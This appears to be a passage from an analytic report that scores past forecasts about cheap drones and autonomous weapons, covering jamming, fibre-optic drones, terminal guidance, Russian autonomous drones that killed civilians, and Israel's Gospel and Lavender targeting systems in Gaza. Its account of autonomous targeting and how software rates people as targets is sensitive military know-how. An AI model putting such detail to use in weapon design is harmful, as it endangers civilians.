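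Estimates of drones' share of the damage vary with what people count. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones accounted for more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). According to Molloy, drones account for about 80 percent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine has damaged or destroyed.

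These numbers can all be right. Several drones may strike the same vehicle, so the share of strikes can be much higher than the share of vehicles destroyed. Drones also film their own attacks, which makes their hits easier to count than those of artillery. Fedorov had championed Ukraine's drone programme for years and had a strong incentive to choose the most impressive measure. Molloy is further from the government, but she relied partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Her lowest figure, 60 percent of equipment losses, is probably the safest to use, and it is still more than the share for all other weapons combined.

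The share of strikes made by drones also depends on the other weapons available. Ukraine was short of artillery shells for long periods, so it used drones for strikes that it would otherwise have made with artillery. An army with plenty of shells might make a lower share of its strikes with drones, even if its drones were just as good.

The cost per hit is less certain, because hit rates vary with jamming, weather and the pilot's skill. A basic FPV drone costs roughly $500. If one in five hits its target, the drones for each hit cost $2,500, the price Hammes expected for a single drone. If heavy jamming reduces that to one in twenty, the cost rises to $10,000, the price of his artillery fuze. These figures leave out the pilots and the reconnaissance drones that find the targets, but the price of a fuze also leaves out the shell, the gun and its crew. So Hammes was right about the price, at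 least when enough drones hit their targets.

He was less accurate about range and training. One of Molloy's interviewees said that a modified commercial drone could fly 15 kilometres out and back "if we are lucky", whereas a standard 155-millimetre shell travels more than 20. Drones also brought a training burden, because Ukraine had to create new military specialities for drone crews and a separate branch of its armed forces.

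### Jamming and the fibre-optic cable

An FPV drone depends on a radio link that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back. A jammer drowns out the signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. In 2023 most of these drones used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz, so jammers could concentrate on those. By 2025 the drones used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Molloy found that neither side's jammers could cover the whole range along the front. If a drone sent older analogue video, soldiers could also tune a receiver to its frequency and see what it was about to attack.

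Hammes had expected autonomy to solve the problem of jamming, and wrote in 2016 that drones that needed no outside input would not be vulnerable to it. Engineers did develop software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight, but they also developed fibre-optic drones, which are a much simpler solution. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies, and commands and video travel along the fibre as light, so there is no radio link to jam. However, the spool is heavy, the length of the fibre limits the drone's range, and the fibre can snag or break. Guiding weapons by wire was an old idea, and Hammes had mentioned wire-guided missiles himself, but only as an expensive alternative to cheap drones.

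Jamming no longer stops every cheap drone, and defenders increasingly have to shoot drones down or catch them. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), written for the French think tank Ifri, concluded that the arrival of fibre-optic drones in 2024 made the race between drones and jammers obsolete. That conclusion is too strong, since Kostiuk and colleagues also describe electronic warfare as a continuous contest, and one of Molloy's interviewees said that radio-controlled drones remained relevant.

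### The defender's costs fell too

The cost argument held only if stopping a drone remained much more expensive than sending one. That was true early in the war, when Ukraine fired costly missiles at cheap long-range drones. Ukraine then added mobile gun teams, simple sensors and small, cheap interceptor drones. Kostiuk and colleagues think the two sides' costs away from the front have gone from severely unbalanced to roughly equal. So Shmuel was partly right about guns, although Ukraine also needed cheap drones of its own.

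The balance between long-range drones and the defenses against them keeps shifting. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), published by the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, tracks Russia's long-range attacks. In one week in May 2026 Russia launched 2,500 long-range drones, including decoys. By then Ukrainian interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types, and Russian launches fell over the following months. Russia responded with faster jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine shot down declined. These figures come largely from Ukrainian sources and exclude the much more numerous FPV drones at the front.

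Defenders need more than cheap interceptors. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025), a study of the American defence of Israel, argues that armies also need to share data so that any sensor can guide any weapon. An interceptor is useless if its crew does not know that a drone is coming.

### Stalemate on land

In 2016 Hammes wrote that cheap drones would give "a significant boost to anyone's defense", and that the result might resemble the period from 1863 to 1917, when anyone who moved above ground within range was easy to kill. He did not expect drones to bring quick victories. The comparison closely fits the war in Ukraine. His prediction of a boost to defence can be scored, but the stalemate cannot, because he said only that drones "may" lead to one.

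The front had largely stopped moving by the end of 2022, when Ukraine made only a few thousand drones a year, so drones did not start the stalemate, but they have made it harder to break. Molloy cites Ukrainian soldiers who called FPV drones their biggest threat, because so many are in the air that they severely limit movement to and from the trenches. CNAS (2024) concluded that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other's innovations. The commercial parts that make drones cheap also make this copying easy, so any advantage was short-lived.

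Drones have had different results away from the trenches. Kostiuk and colleagues credit Ukraine's naval drones with pushing back a far stronger Russian fleet and securing export routes, though not with giving Ukraine control of the sea. Operation Spiderweb, the truck-launched attack on Russian bomber bases in 2025, closely matched Hammes's prediction that small drones would attack aircraft on the ground. In *To Prevent the Next Pearl Harbor, America Must Invest in Drone Defenses*, Cronin (2025) writes that the attack crippled Russia's bomber fleet, but he was writing for an investment firm that backs defence companies, so the claim is best read as advocacy. He also notes that weeks later Israel used small drones against Iranian air defences, which the sceptics had expected to protect states from drones.

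Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones have transformed warfare through sheer numbers. But a weapon can change how soldiers move and die without deciding who wins. Horowitz later wrote about "precise mass", meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers.

The sceptics' forecast about large drones has also held up fairly well. The main exception is the 2020 war in which Azerbaijan used Turkish-made Bayraktar drones to destroy much of the Armenian side's armour. Whether the drones decided that war is debatable, but their effect was clearly not minimal.

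Putin's forecast looks much worse. Russia and Ukraine have destroyed huge numbers of each other's drones, and neither had surrendered by October 2026. Both replace their losses quickly, and soldiers still have to take and hold the ground. One could argue that his claim is untested, because neither side has run out of drones. He gave no date, so the ten-year rule sets the deadline at September 2027.

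### Swarms in the strict sense are rare

Engineers had a working swarm by January 2017, when the Pentagon announced a test in which 103 small unarmed drones made decisions collectively. In combat, however, CNAS found in 2024 that people still piloted most Russian and Ukrainian drones and that the drones were not broadly networked. Two years later, Kostiuk and colleagues still found limited teaming between people and machines rather than large-scale swarming, because communications and software were not reliable enough. A fibre-optic cable does not solve this problem, because it connects a drone to its pilot, not to other drones.

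The Cipher Brief, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Ukrainian units had used AI-powered swarms more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. This shows that such weapons exist, but 100 swarms of eight drones would total only 800, compared with the 200,000 drones that Ukraine used in an average month in 2025.

Scharre expected armies to need swarms because one operator per drone would cost too much. He seems to have underestimated how many drones one pilot can fly, one after another, when the drones are disposable and each flight is short. If a pilot flies five drones a day, an army can use 200,000 a month with about 1,300 pilots on duty at a time. The total is higher because pilots need support crews and days off, but Ukraine clearly found enough people. Swarms may still become common later. In his Senate testimony, Scharre (2015) spoke of changes over the coming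 decades, so a fair deadline for their widespread use is at least 20 years away.

### The Navy's last crewed fighter

In April 2015, US Navy Secretary Ray Mabus made a related forecast about much more expensive aircraft. He said the F-35 should be, and "almost certainly will be", the last crewed strike fighter the Navy would ever buy or fly. The statement was partly advocacy, but "almost certainly will be" is an unusually confident forecast.

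Less than a year later, the Navy turned its planned carrier-based strike and surveillance drone into a tanker. In spring 2025 it was considering bids for the F/A-XX, a planned fighter with a pilot on board. The F/A-XX is meant to replace the older F/A-18 rather than the F-35, but buying it would still prove Mabus wrong. No F/A-XX is in service yet. Because Mabus said "ever", the ten-year rule for undated forecasts does not apply. His claim is not yet due and can't be confirmed for decades, although it could be proved wrong at any time.

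### The scores

The 2014 forecast for which Hammes set a deadline was mostly right. CNAS's *Countering the Swarm* (2025) describes drone attacks on American bases in Iraq from October 2023, and American forces also faced such attacks in Syria and the Red Sea before the deadline. They faced few in Afghanistan before leaving in 2021, so Hammes exaggerated when he wrote "every" deployment.

His 2016 forecast about replacing artillery gets half marks for readiness because he was right about price and accuracy but wrong about range and training. His forecast about defence loses a little credit because drones have also helped attackers hit air bases and cities. His forecast about jamming gets 0.25 because autonomy protected some drones for the last part of their flight, while others relied on cables or new radio frequencies.

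| Forecaster and date | Claim as reworded | Deadline | Score | Way of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammes, July 2014 | US forces will face cheap-drone attacks on every combat deployment (adoption) | July 2024 | 0.75 | Cost-trend reasoning |
| Hammes, January 2016 | Drones cheaper than a $10,000 fuze will outrange artillery and need less training and supply | January 2026 | Readiness 0.5; adoption in large numbers 1 | Cost-trend reasoning |
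| Hammes, January 2016 | Cheap drones will greatly strengthen the defence (effect) | January 2026 | 0.75 | Cost-trend reasoning |
| Hammes, January 2016 | Autonomy will make cheap drones immune to jamming (readiness) | January 2026 | 0.25 | Cost-trend reasoning |
| Hambling, December 2015 | Many small drones will be more formidable than a few Predators or Reapers | December 2025 | Readiness 1; adoption 1; effect 1 | Cost-trend reasoning |
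| Hambling, December 2015 | One operator will routinely control many drones in combat (adoption) | December 2025 | 0 | Cost-trend reasoning |
| Scharre, October 2014 | Cooperating swarms will work, spread and give a significant advantage | 2035 | Readiness 1; adoption and effect not yet due | Cost-trend reasoning |
| Scharre, March 2015 | Armies with many drones will not be able to afford to control each one remotely (adoption) | March 2025 | 0 | Bottleneck reasoning |
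| Horowitz and colleagues, autumn 2016 | Large armed drones will have minimal impact on wars between states (effect) | Autumn 2026 | 0.75 | Bottleneck reasoning |
| Horowitz and colleagues, autumn 2016 | Current-generation armed drones, such as the Reaper, will not be decisive in wars between states (effect) | Autumn 2026 | 0.75 | Bottleneck reasoning |
| Putin, September 2017 | A side whose drones are destroyed by enemy drones will surrender (effect) | September 2027 | Not yet due | Incentive reasoning |
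| Mabus, April 2015 | The US Navy will never buy or fly a newer crewed strike fighter than the F-35 (adoption) | None ("ever") | Not yet due | Target repeating |

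## Forecasts that weapons would choose their own targets within years

Hammes and Hambling mainly predicted how cheap drones would become and how many of them armies would buy. Between 2015 and 2018, a group of AI researchers, an American general, a Chinese arms executive and a sceptical robotics professor gave four different forecasts of when a weapon would be able to pick its own targets.

### The four forecasts

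The open letter of July 2015 said that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible "practically if not legally" and "within years, not decades". The first phrase makes this a claim about readiness. Under the scoring rule for "years, not decades", the deadline is July 2025. The letter based its forecast on the general progress of AI and did not say which engineering problems remained. Its example, a quadcopter that hunts people who fit a description, is a demanding test because people are smaller and more varied than tanks or radars.

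General Selva spoke at CSIS on 25 August 2016. Military.com's report, *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions*, opens with an estimate by scientists that the world was "about a decade" from a weapon that could decide what and when to kill. The forecast is third-hand, since the wording is the reporter's and the scientists are not named. Garamone (2016), of the Pentagon's news service, reports that Selva said in the same talk that a fully robotic system able to decide whether to cause harm was already possible: "It's not terribly refined, it's not terribly good, but it is here."

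The two remarks conflict only if they describe the same weapon. Garamone describes a true autonomous weapon as one whose onboard computer decides whether to use deadly force, within limits that people have programmed. The Harpy fits that description. The scientists presumably meant a weapon that could tell one kind of target from another in a cluttered place, which is much harder than homing in on a radar signal, as the Harpy does. "It is here" is a claim about 2016, so only the estimate of a decade can be scored as a forecast.

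Zeng Yi, a senior executive at China's third-largest defence company, spoke at the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing on 25 October 2018. According to CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. This is also a paraphrase, but it fits the remarks that CNAS quotes directly, such as "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." Zeng was describing the expectations of a company that sold weapons. His prediction was harder to fulfil than those of the letter's signatories or Selva's scientists because "commonplace" requires adoption.

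The doubter was Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who had become a professor at Duke University. In January 2017 the London think tank Chatham House published her paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*. She sorted mental work into four levels: skills, such as holding an aircraft steady; rules, such as following a checklist; knowledge; and expertise, which people need when a situation is unfamiliar. Computers do well at skills and rules if their sensors work, but they do worse at knowledge and expertise, and the gap grows with uncertainty. She concluded that AI would need "many years" to approximate human intelligence in conditions like the fog of war. Because "many years" has no obvious threshold, the ten-year rule for undated forecasts sets the deadline at January 2027.

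### How a drone takes over from its pilot

The pilot of a basic FPV drone navigates, spots a target, decides to attack it and steers the drone into it. Software can take over these tasks one at a time.

Autonomy can start with navigation, while a person still chooses where the drone goes. A drone that has lost its satellite signal can stay on course by comparing its camera view with stored images of the ground. Cruise missiles used versions of this method during the Cold War, and long-range drones now use it regularly.

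Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target. The operator picks out a vehicle on the video feed, and the software follows that patch of the image even if the vehicle moves or the drone loses its link to the operator. Under the Pentagon's definition, the drone is semi-autonomous because a human selected the target. Armies now use terminal guidance on a mass scale.

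Software can also recognise classes of target, such as tanks, trucks or guns, after developers train it on thousands of labelled pictures. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, reports that recognition range had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions. Most of the time the software only suggests a target and the operator decides. Drones still only occasionally act on the label without an operator's approval.

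In the last stage, people send a drone to an area or along a route, and it searches for, selects and attacks targets with no link to an operator. At this stage the drone meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Investigators have reported such drones in Ukraine since 2025, most of them Russian, but in small numbers compared with ordinary FPV drones.

Some more advanced capabilities are still only claims. In May 2025 the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced a "mothership" drone that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and find and strike targets by itself. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) judged that it was unclear how autonomous such motherships really were, because both sides were still testing them.

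### Libya in 2020

The first famous case came well before the war in Ukraine. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar the year before. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. According to the panel, its users had programmed it to attack without a data connection to an operator. Many news outlets then reported that an autonomous weapon had probably killed people for the first time.

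The panel had not said that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, and it published no evidence that any particular drone had flown in an autonomous mode. The "or" in its sentence also allows for attacks by ordinary remotely piloted aircraft. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious reason to say so after news reports described his product as a killer robot, and the company had previously advertised the drone's machine learning.

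Wreckage could not have shown whether the drone was flying itself, because a drone that can fly with or without a pilot looks the same afterwards in either case. We therefore learn little from Libya about whether the weapons worked, and the case matters mainly for the timing of the scientists' forecast. If a Kargu-2 hunted soldiers by itself in 2020, the estimate of a decade was much too long, since under the 30 percent rule the window for a ten-year forecast from August 2016 did not open until August 2023.

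### Terminal guidance up to the middle of 2025

The most quoted figure on AI in drones comes from CSIS's study of Ukraine. Drones that steered themselves to the target succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for those steered by pilots all the way. With self-steering drones, operators needed one or two per target instead of eight or nine.

An army would have good reason to pay for this even if the real improvement was smaller. If a drone costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. At 75 percent, each hit costs about $670, plus the price of the guidance. The guidance therefore pays for itself if it adds less than $2,000 to each drone. If it only doubles the hit rate, it is still worth buying for less than $500 per drone.

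The figure needs some caution. CSIS relied partly on interviews with the companies that make the software, and it counts a strike as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. It also describes the improvement as three to four times, which matches only the upper end of the old range, since going from 10 percent to 70 would be a sevenfold increase.

Very few drones had the software at the time. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. CSIS concluded that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. It defined autonomy as the ability to pursue a goal in complex and unpredictable surroundings with little or no supervision, which is a stricter standard than the Pentagon's for an autonomous weapon.

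On 2 June 2025, eight weeks before the letter's deadline, Stepanenko similarly concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone gained automatic target lock in 2023, but footage from January 2024 showed one lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested similar software for almost two years called it "raw". He said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble following moving targets.

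That is hard to reconcile with the one-kilometre recognition range that CSIS reported a few months earlier. The two sources may have been describing different drones. The manufacturer said that guidance worked normally on longer-range fixed-wing drones but less well on the small quadcopters used at the front. Developers may also have given CSIS their best results. In any case, many units chose fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and already worked.

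Yet the same ISW report contains the best evidence that the letter's signatories were right. On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described a new Russian drone that flew in groups of up to six, with coloured wings so that the drones could recognise one another. It reportedly navigated using the terrain below, then detected, classified and selected targets, and no operator had to authorise the strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day. That is 900 to 1,500 a month, a lot for a trial but less than one percent of the drones that Ukraine alone was using, so the weapon could be ready without yet having revolutionised warfare.

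### AI guidance becomes ordinary

Terminal guidance spread quickly after that. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025. Fixed-wing drones followed in the spring of 2026 and began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe does not say how many drones carry the software, so the evidence for mass adoption is weaker than the production figures for drones as a whole. But Meduza, a Russian-language outlet with no stake in Ukraine's drone programme, gives a similar picture in *NYT* (2026), its summary of a *New York Times* investigation. It says that both sides had used machine vision at scale, but until then only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen.

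Axe calls these weapons "autonomous attack drones", although he describes software that completes an attack when the operator loses contact. Journalists often use "autonomous" this way, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the hard part of the prediction was that weapons would choose their own targets.

In September 2026, McAuliffe wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that both armies had fielded semi-autonomous drones, but that fully autonomous ones did not yet dominate the battlefield. She thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones would be operating at once within the next few years.

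### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone with the coloured wings is called the V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, written four years into the full-scale invasion, concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous weapon in the V2U. Ukrainian engineers who took captured drones apart found enough computing power on board to run recognition software, but none of the equipment an operator would need to control one. The V2U's behaviour in combat also suggested that it was autonomous.

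The missing radio is much better evidence than the UN panel had in Libya. A Kargu-2 with a radio might have had a pilot, but if a drone cannot receive commands, nobody can have approved its final attack. However, the missing radio does not show how well the drone chooses targets, or even that it chooses them, because it could be flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones of another type, the Molniya, attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators told the *New York Times* that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that a group of about six had flown in without transmitting anything. They also read the unencrypted software of the drone that struck the city and said it showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. *Fully autonomous Russian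 drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. CSIS also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, so these deaths may not have been the first.

According to Meduza, the investigators believe that an operator directs the drone to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks the exact point to hit, such as a propane tank. If the target was the station, a person selected it and the weapon was arguably semi-autonomous, but if it was the tank, the drone selected it. Both readings are defensible because the Pentagon's directive doesn't specify how narrowly to define a target.

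The drone also seems to have failed to reach its target. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and exploded first, scattering fragments across the area, so it would be wrong to say that software selected the three people who died as targets. Despite its headline, Dubow's *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026) says only that the attack "may be the first case" in which a Russian drone relied entirely on its own computer to choose a target and explode.

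Almost all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who gain sympathy and perhaps tighter export controls from such stories. But they did let reporters photograph the computers inside two other drones from the attack. According to Fedorov, Ukraine is also using occupied Crimea to test drones that select their own targets. No one had reported deaths from those tests by late August.

### Kyiv, 2 December 2026

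The most recent and most confusing case is Russia's attack of 2 December 2026, when it sent 29 jet-powered drones against Kyiv and its suburbs in daylight. They killed nine people, injured 47, and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, who attributed the scattered hits to the city's own defences. He said one jamming system stopped the drones from using satellite navigation, and another cut the radio links of those flown by remote pilots. The drones then fell back on their onboard systems and attacked, in effect, "anywhere".

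Other reports support part of this. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) also says the drones used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. It cites an analyst who thinks Russia is using Ukrainian cities as a test range to improve the software. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, says Russia increasingly uses AI target detection over Kyiv to get around jamming.

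A drone that strikes "anywhere" may not be selecting a target in any useful sense. Beskrestnov said that a standard Shahed, the long-range attack drone Russia uses most, keeps searching after it loses remote guidance until it runs out of fuel, and that the drones on 2 December followed a different program. If that program made them dive into whatever building came next, they were out of human control but were not choosing targets. Nobody has yet published an examination of the wreckage that would show whether they were.

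People may also have directed some of the strikes on the capital. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, described in October how Russia fits cameras to long-range drones and connects them in a mesh network, in which each drone passes on signals for the others. That could let a distant pilot see the target and steer. Rob Lee, an analyst whom Skuratov quotes, attributes the growing number of hits in central Kyiv to a change in Russian tactics and a greater willingness to take risks. If he is right, people chose to strike that district, whether or not they also chose the individual buildings.

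Cummings's four levels help to explain what happened in both cities. Holding a course and following a marked vehicle take skill, while attacking anything that resembles a propane tank means following a rule. Software can now do both, at least some of the time. Knowing whether an opera house full of people is a sensible or lawful target takes judgement, and nothing in the reports suggests that the drones had any. Her argument is holding up well as a description of the technology, but it is a poor guide to when weapons would appear, because an army willing to hit the wrong building can use them long before the software is good.

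### Why jamming mattered

Developers put software into drones more to overcome jamming than to make weapons intelligent. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer whom Axe cites, served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024 and came away disillusioned, largely because jammers easily cut the drones' links. Terminal guidance works against a jammer next to the target, because the pilot can mark the target before the link fails, but not against jammers all along the front, which may cut the link soon after launch. According to Stepanenko, a Ukrainian chief executive blamed slow progress in 2024 on jamming along the front and weak software.

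Each improvement in jamming therefore leaves less of the targeting decision to a person. A drone that loses its satellite signal needs to navigate by sight, and one that will lose its link to the pilot in the last few hundred metres needs terminal guidance. Over a city that jams both signals for the whole approach, a drone has to choose its own target, fly to a fixed point by sight, or miss. Defenders do not intend this, but Beskrestnov's account of Kyiv is a clear example.

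Besides jamming, the causes included manpower and training. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants machines to replace its soldiers in direct combat. Self-steering drones also need less skilled pilots, and CSIS found that people could learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day. But if the radio had always worked, even armies short of soldiers would have had reason to keep pilots steering the drones.

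None of the four forecasts depended on jamming. The letter's signatories based theirs on progress in AI, Selva relayed an estimate without its reasoning, Zeng described a general trend towards intelligent machines, and Cummings was concerned with perception and judgement. Hammes did connect jamming with autonomy in his 2016 forecast, but he expected autonomy to solve the problem more completely than it has.

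The Pentagon's lawyers and planners had foreseen this even earlier. In 2012, Directive 3000.09 required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not select and attack new targets if it lost communications, unless an authorised human had already chosen them. This is a design rule rather than a prediction, so it isn't scored. But someone who read it in 2012 as a warning about what other armies might do would have had a better idea of how autonomous weapons would arrive than most readers of the 2015 letter.

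### How the definition changes the scores

The scores for three of the four forecasts depend heavily on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The grid runs from the loosest definition to the strictest. "Already true" means the claim cannot be scored because such weapons existed, or were common, when the forecaster spoke.

| What counts as autonomous | Open letter | Selva's scientists | Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|
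| Software completes an attack on a target that a person marked | Already true | Already true | 0.75 |
| The Pentagon's definition, which includes the Harpy and supervised air defences | Already true | Already true | Already true |
| The weapon recognises and attacks vehicles, buildings or people by sight, with no link | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The weapon understands "higher level intent", as in the British definition of 2011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

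Homing weapons already met the loosest definition, so under it the letter's signatories and the scientists had nothing left to predict. Zeng can still earn credit in the first row if the claim covers only drones with image recognition, which were rare in 2018. Image recognition became common on one side's FPV drones during 2025, but on other types of drone only after his deadline.

The third row is the fairest test because its claim was false in 2015 and evidence can settle it. The letter gets full marks because of the V2U, a drone that investigators had described ten weeks before the deadline. If the Ukrainian specialists were wrong about that drone, the score would fall to 0 for July 2025. There is no good evidence that anyone had the weapon in the letter's own example, a quadcopter that could search for people of a certain description and attack them. However, software that can recognise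 a person is easy to get, and the lack of a known case does not prove that nobody could have built one.

The scientists Selva cited also score 1. The V2U appeared about eight years and nine months after his talk, within the seven to thirteen years that the 30 percent rule allows. The *New York Times* published its investigation of the Zaporizhzhia attack on 24 August 2026, one day before the tenth anniversary of his talk.

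Zeng gets 0.25 because one army was launching such drones every day by his deadline, but in numbers few people would call commonplace. He might have scored better with a date of 2028 or 2030. Cummings is not in the grid because her claim was about human-level judgement and does not depend on the definition of a weapon. Her deadline is a month away, and the use of drones over Kyiv is no reason to expect her to be wrong.

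| Forecaster and date | Claim as reworded | Deadline | Score | Way of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July 2015 | Armies will be able to deploy weapons that find and attack targets by sight without a link (readiness) | July 2025 | 1 | Cost-trend reasoning |
| Open letter, July 2015 | Armies will be able to deploy quadcopters that hunt people who fit a description (readiness) | July 2025 | Cannot be scored (no usable evidence) | Cost-trend reasoning |
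| Scientists cited by Selva, August 2016 | A weapon that decides what and when to kill will exist (readiness) | August 2026 | 1 | None given |
| Selva, August 2016 | A crude autonomous weapon "is here" | None | Cannot be scored (not a forecast) | None given |
| Zeng, October 2018 | Lethal autonomous weapons will be commonplace (adoption) | December 2025 | 0.25 | Target repeating |
| Zeng, October 2018 | No people will fight on the battlefield (adoption) | October 2028 | Not yet due | Target repeating |
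| Cummings, January 2017 | AI will not match human judgement in the fog of war (readiness) | January 2027 | Not yet due | Bottleneck reasoning |

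## Forecasts that humans would keep the decision to kill, tested in Gaza and elsewhere

Cummings doubted that software would soon match human judgement in war. In 2015 and 2016, the Pentagon's leaders argued about whether armies would still have people make the decision to kill even when a machine was faster.

### The disagreement inside the Pentagon

Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, said at an event on 30 March 2016 that "we will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision", according to the NZ Herald. He allowed an exception for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He had applied the same exception to air defence in his CNAS speech three months earlier. Israel's Iron Dome was already calculating which incoming rockets would land on empty ground and letting them fall.

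This exception is bigger than it sounds, because air defences can also kill people. In 2003 American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three aviators.

Work also left room for the policy to change. *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016), a report by AFP, quotes him as saying that the United States would "have to make decisions on how we best can compete" if a rival delegated more to machines. In May 2017 he said he would still allow a crew to give a missile five targets in order of priority, as long as the missile dived into the sea or destroyed itself if it could not find the fifth. According to Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear*, he ruled out weapons that choose for themselves, but only "at this time".

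He also thought authoritarian rivals saw their own people as the weak link and would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions", as the Soviet Union had when it planned its network of sensors and missiles. He expected Americans working with machines to beat these rivals, citing a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers defeated grandmasters and chess programs.

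Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, was less sure. Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) reports an August 2016 talk in which he described an Israeli experiment where a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed its gun, then waited for a human to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back," Kendall said. He expected other countries to do so and feared that the United States would then have "a fundamental disadvantage".

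Kendall argued that an army that worries less about killing civilians can decide more quickly, and that speed wins fights. He thought Work might be right that people and machines together make better decisions than machines alone, but he did not know how long that would remain true. Chess supports his doubt, because programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

The same day, Army leaders objected that American soldiers would not compromise on protecting civilians. General David Perkins added that autonomy was nothing new, because nobody can call back a fired artillery shell if a school bus drives into its path. A Pentagon spokesman then said that Kendall had never suggested changing the policy. Kendall likewise said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Battlefield Transformations* that he fully supported human control but was "not sure that others will" keep it.

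Their boss, Defence Secretary Ash Carter, based his prediction on public opinion. "I'm certain our public will insist on a human being involved," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need for a Human in the Loop*. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who chaired a board advising the Pentagon, said a person should stay in the loop for any use of force. His statement gets no score because it is a recommendation, not a forecast.

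### How the Israeli systems chose targets

Work and Carter were talking about the United States, so events in Gaza cannot prove either of them right or wrong. But Gaza is the best evidence so far of how people make decisions when software proposes targets faster than they can examine them.

The Israeli army used at least two decision-support systems in Gaza. One of them, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings to bomb. +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, cites seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services, who said that the Gospel processes surveillance data and that the places it recommends include the homes of suspected militants. Each target file gives the number of civilians likely to die. One of the seven said that a human looks at the target before the attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

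Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, Israel attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it had attacked between 103 and 122 a day and, according to intelligence sources, had run out of worthwhile targets after three weeks. This explains why the army wanted the software, although the totals do not show how many targets came from it.

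The second system, Lavender, rates people. For +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six intelligence officers who had served in the war described how it worked:

1. The army trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, so that it could find people with similar patterns. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones every few months.
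2. The software gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100.
3. Officers set the rating above which a person became a target. On days when they ran short of targets, they lowered it.
4. An officer checked that the target was a man, for instance by listening to a recording of his voice. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each.
5. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when the man entered his family's home.
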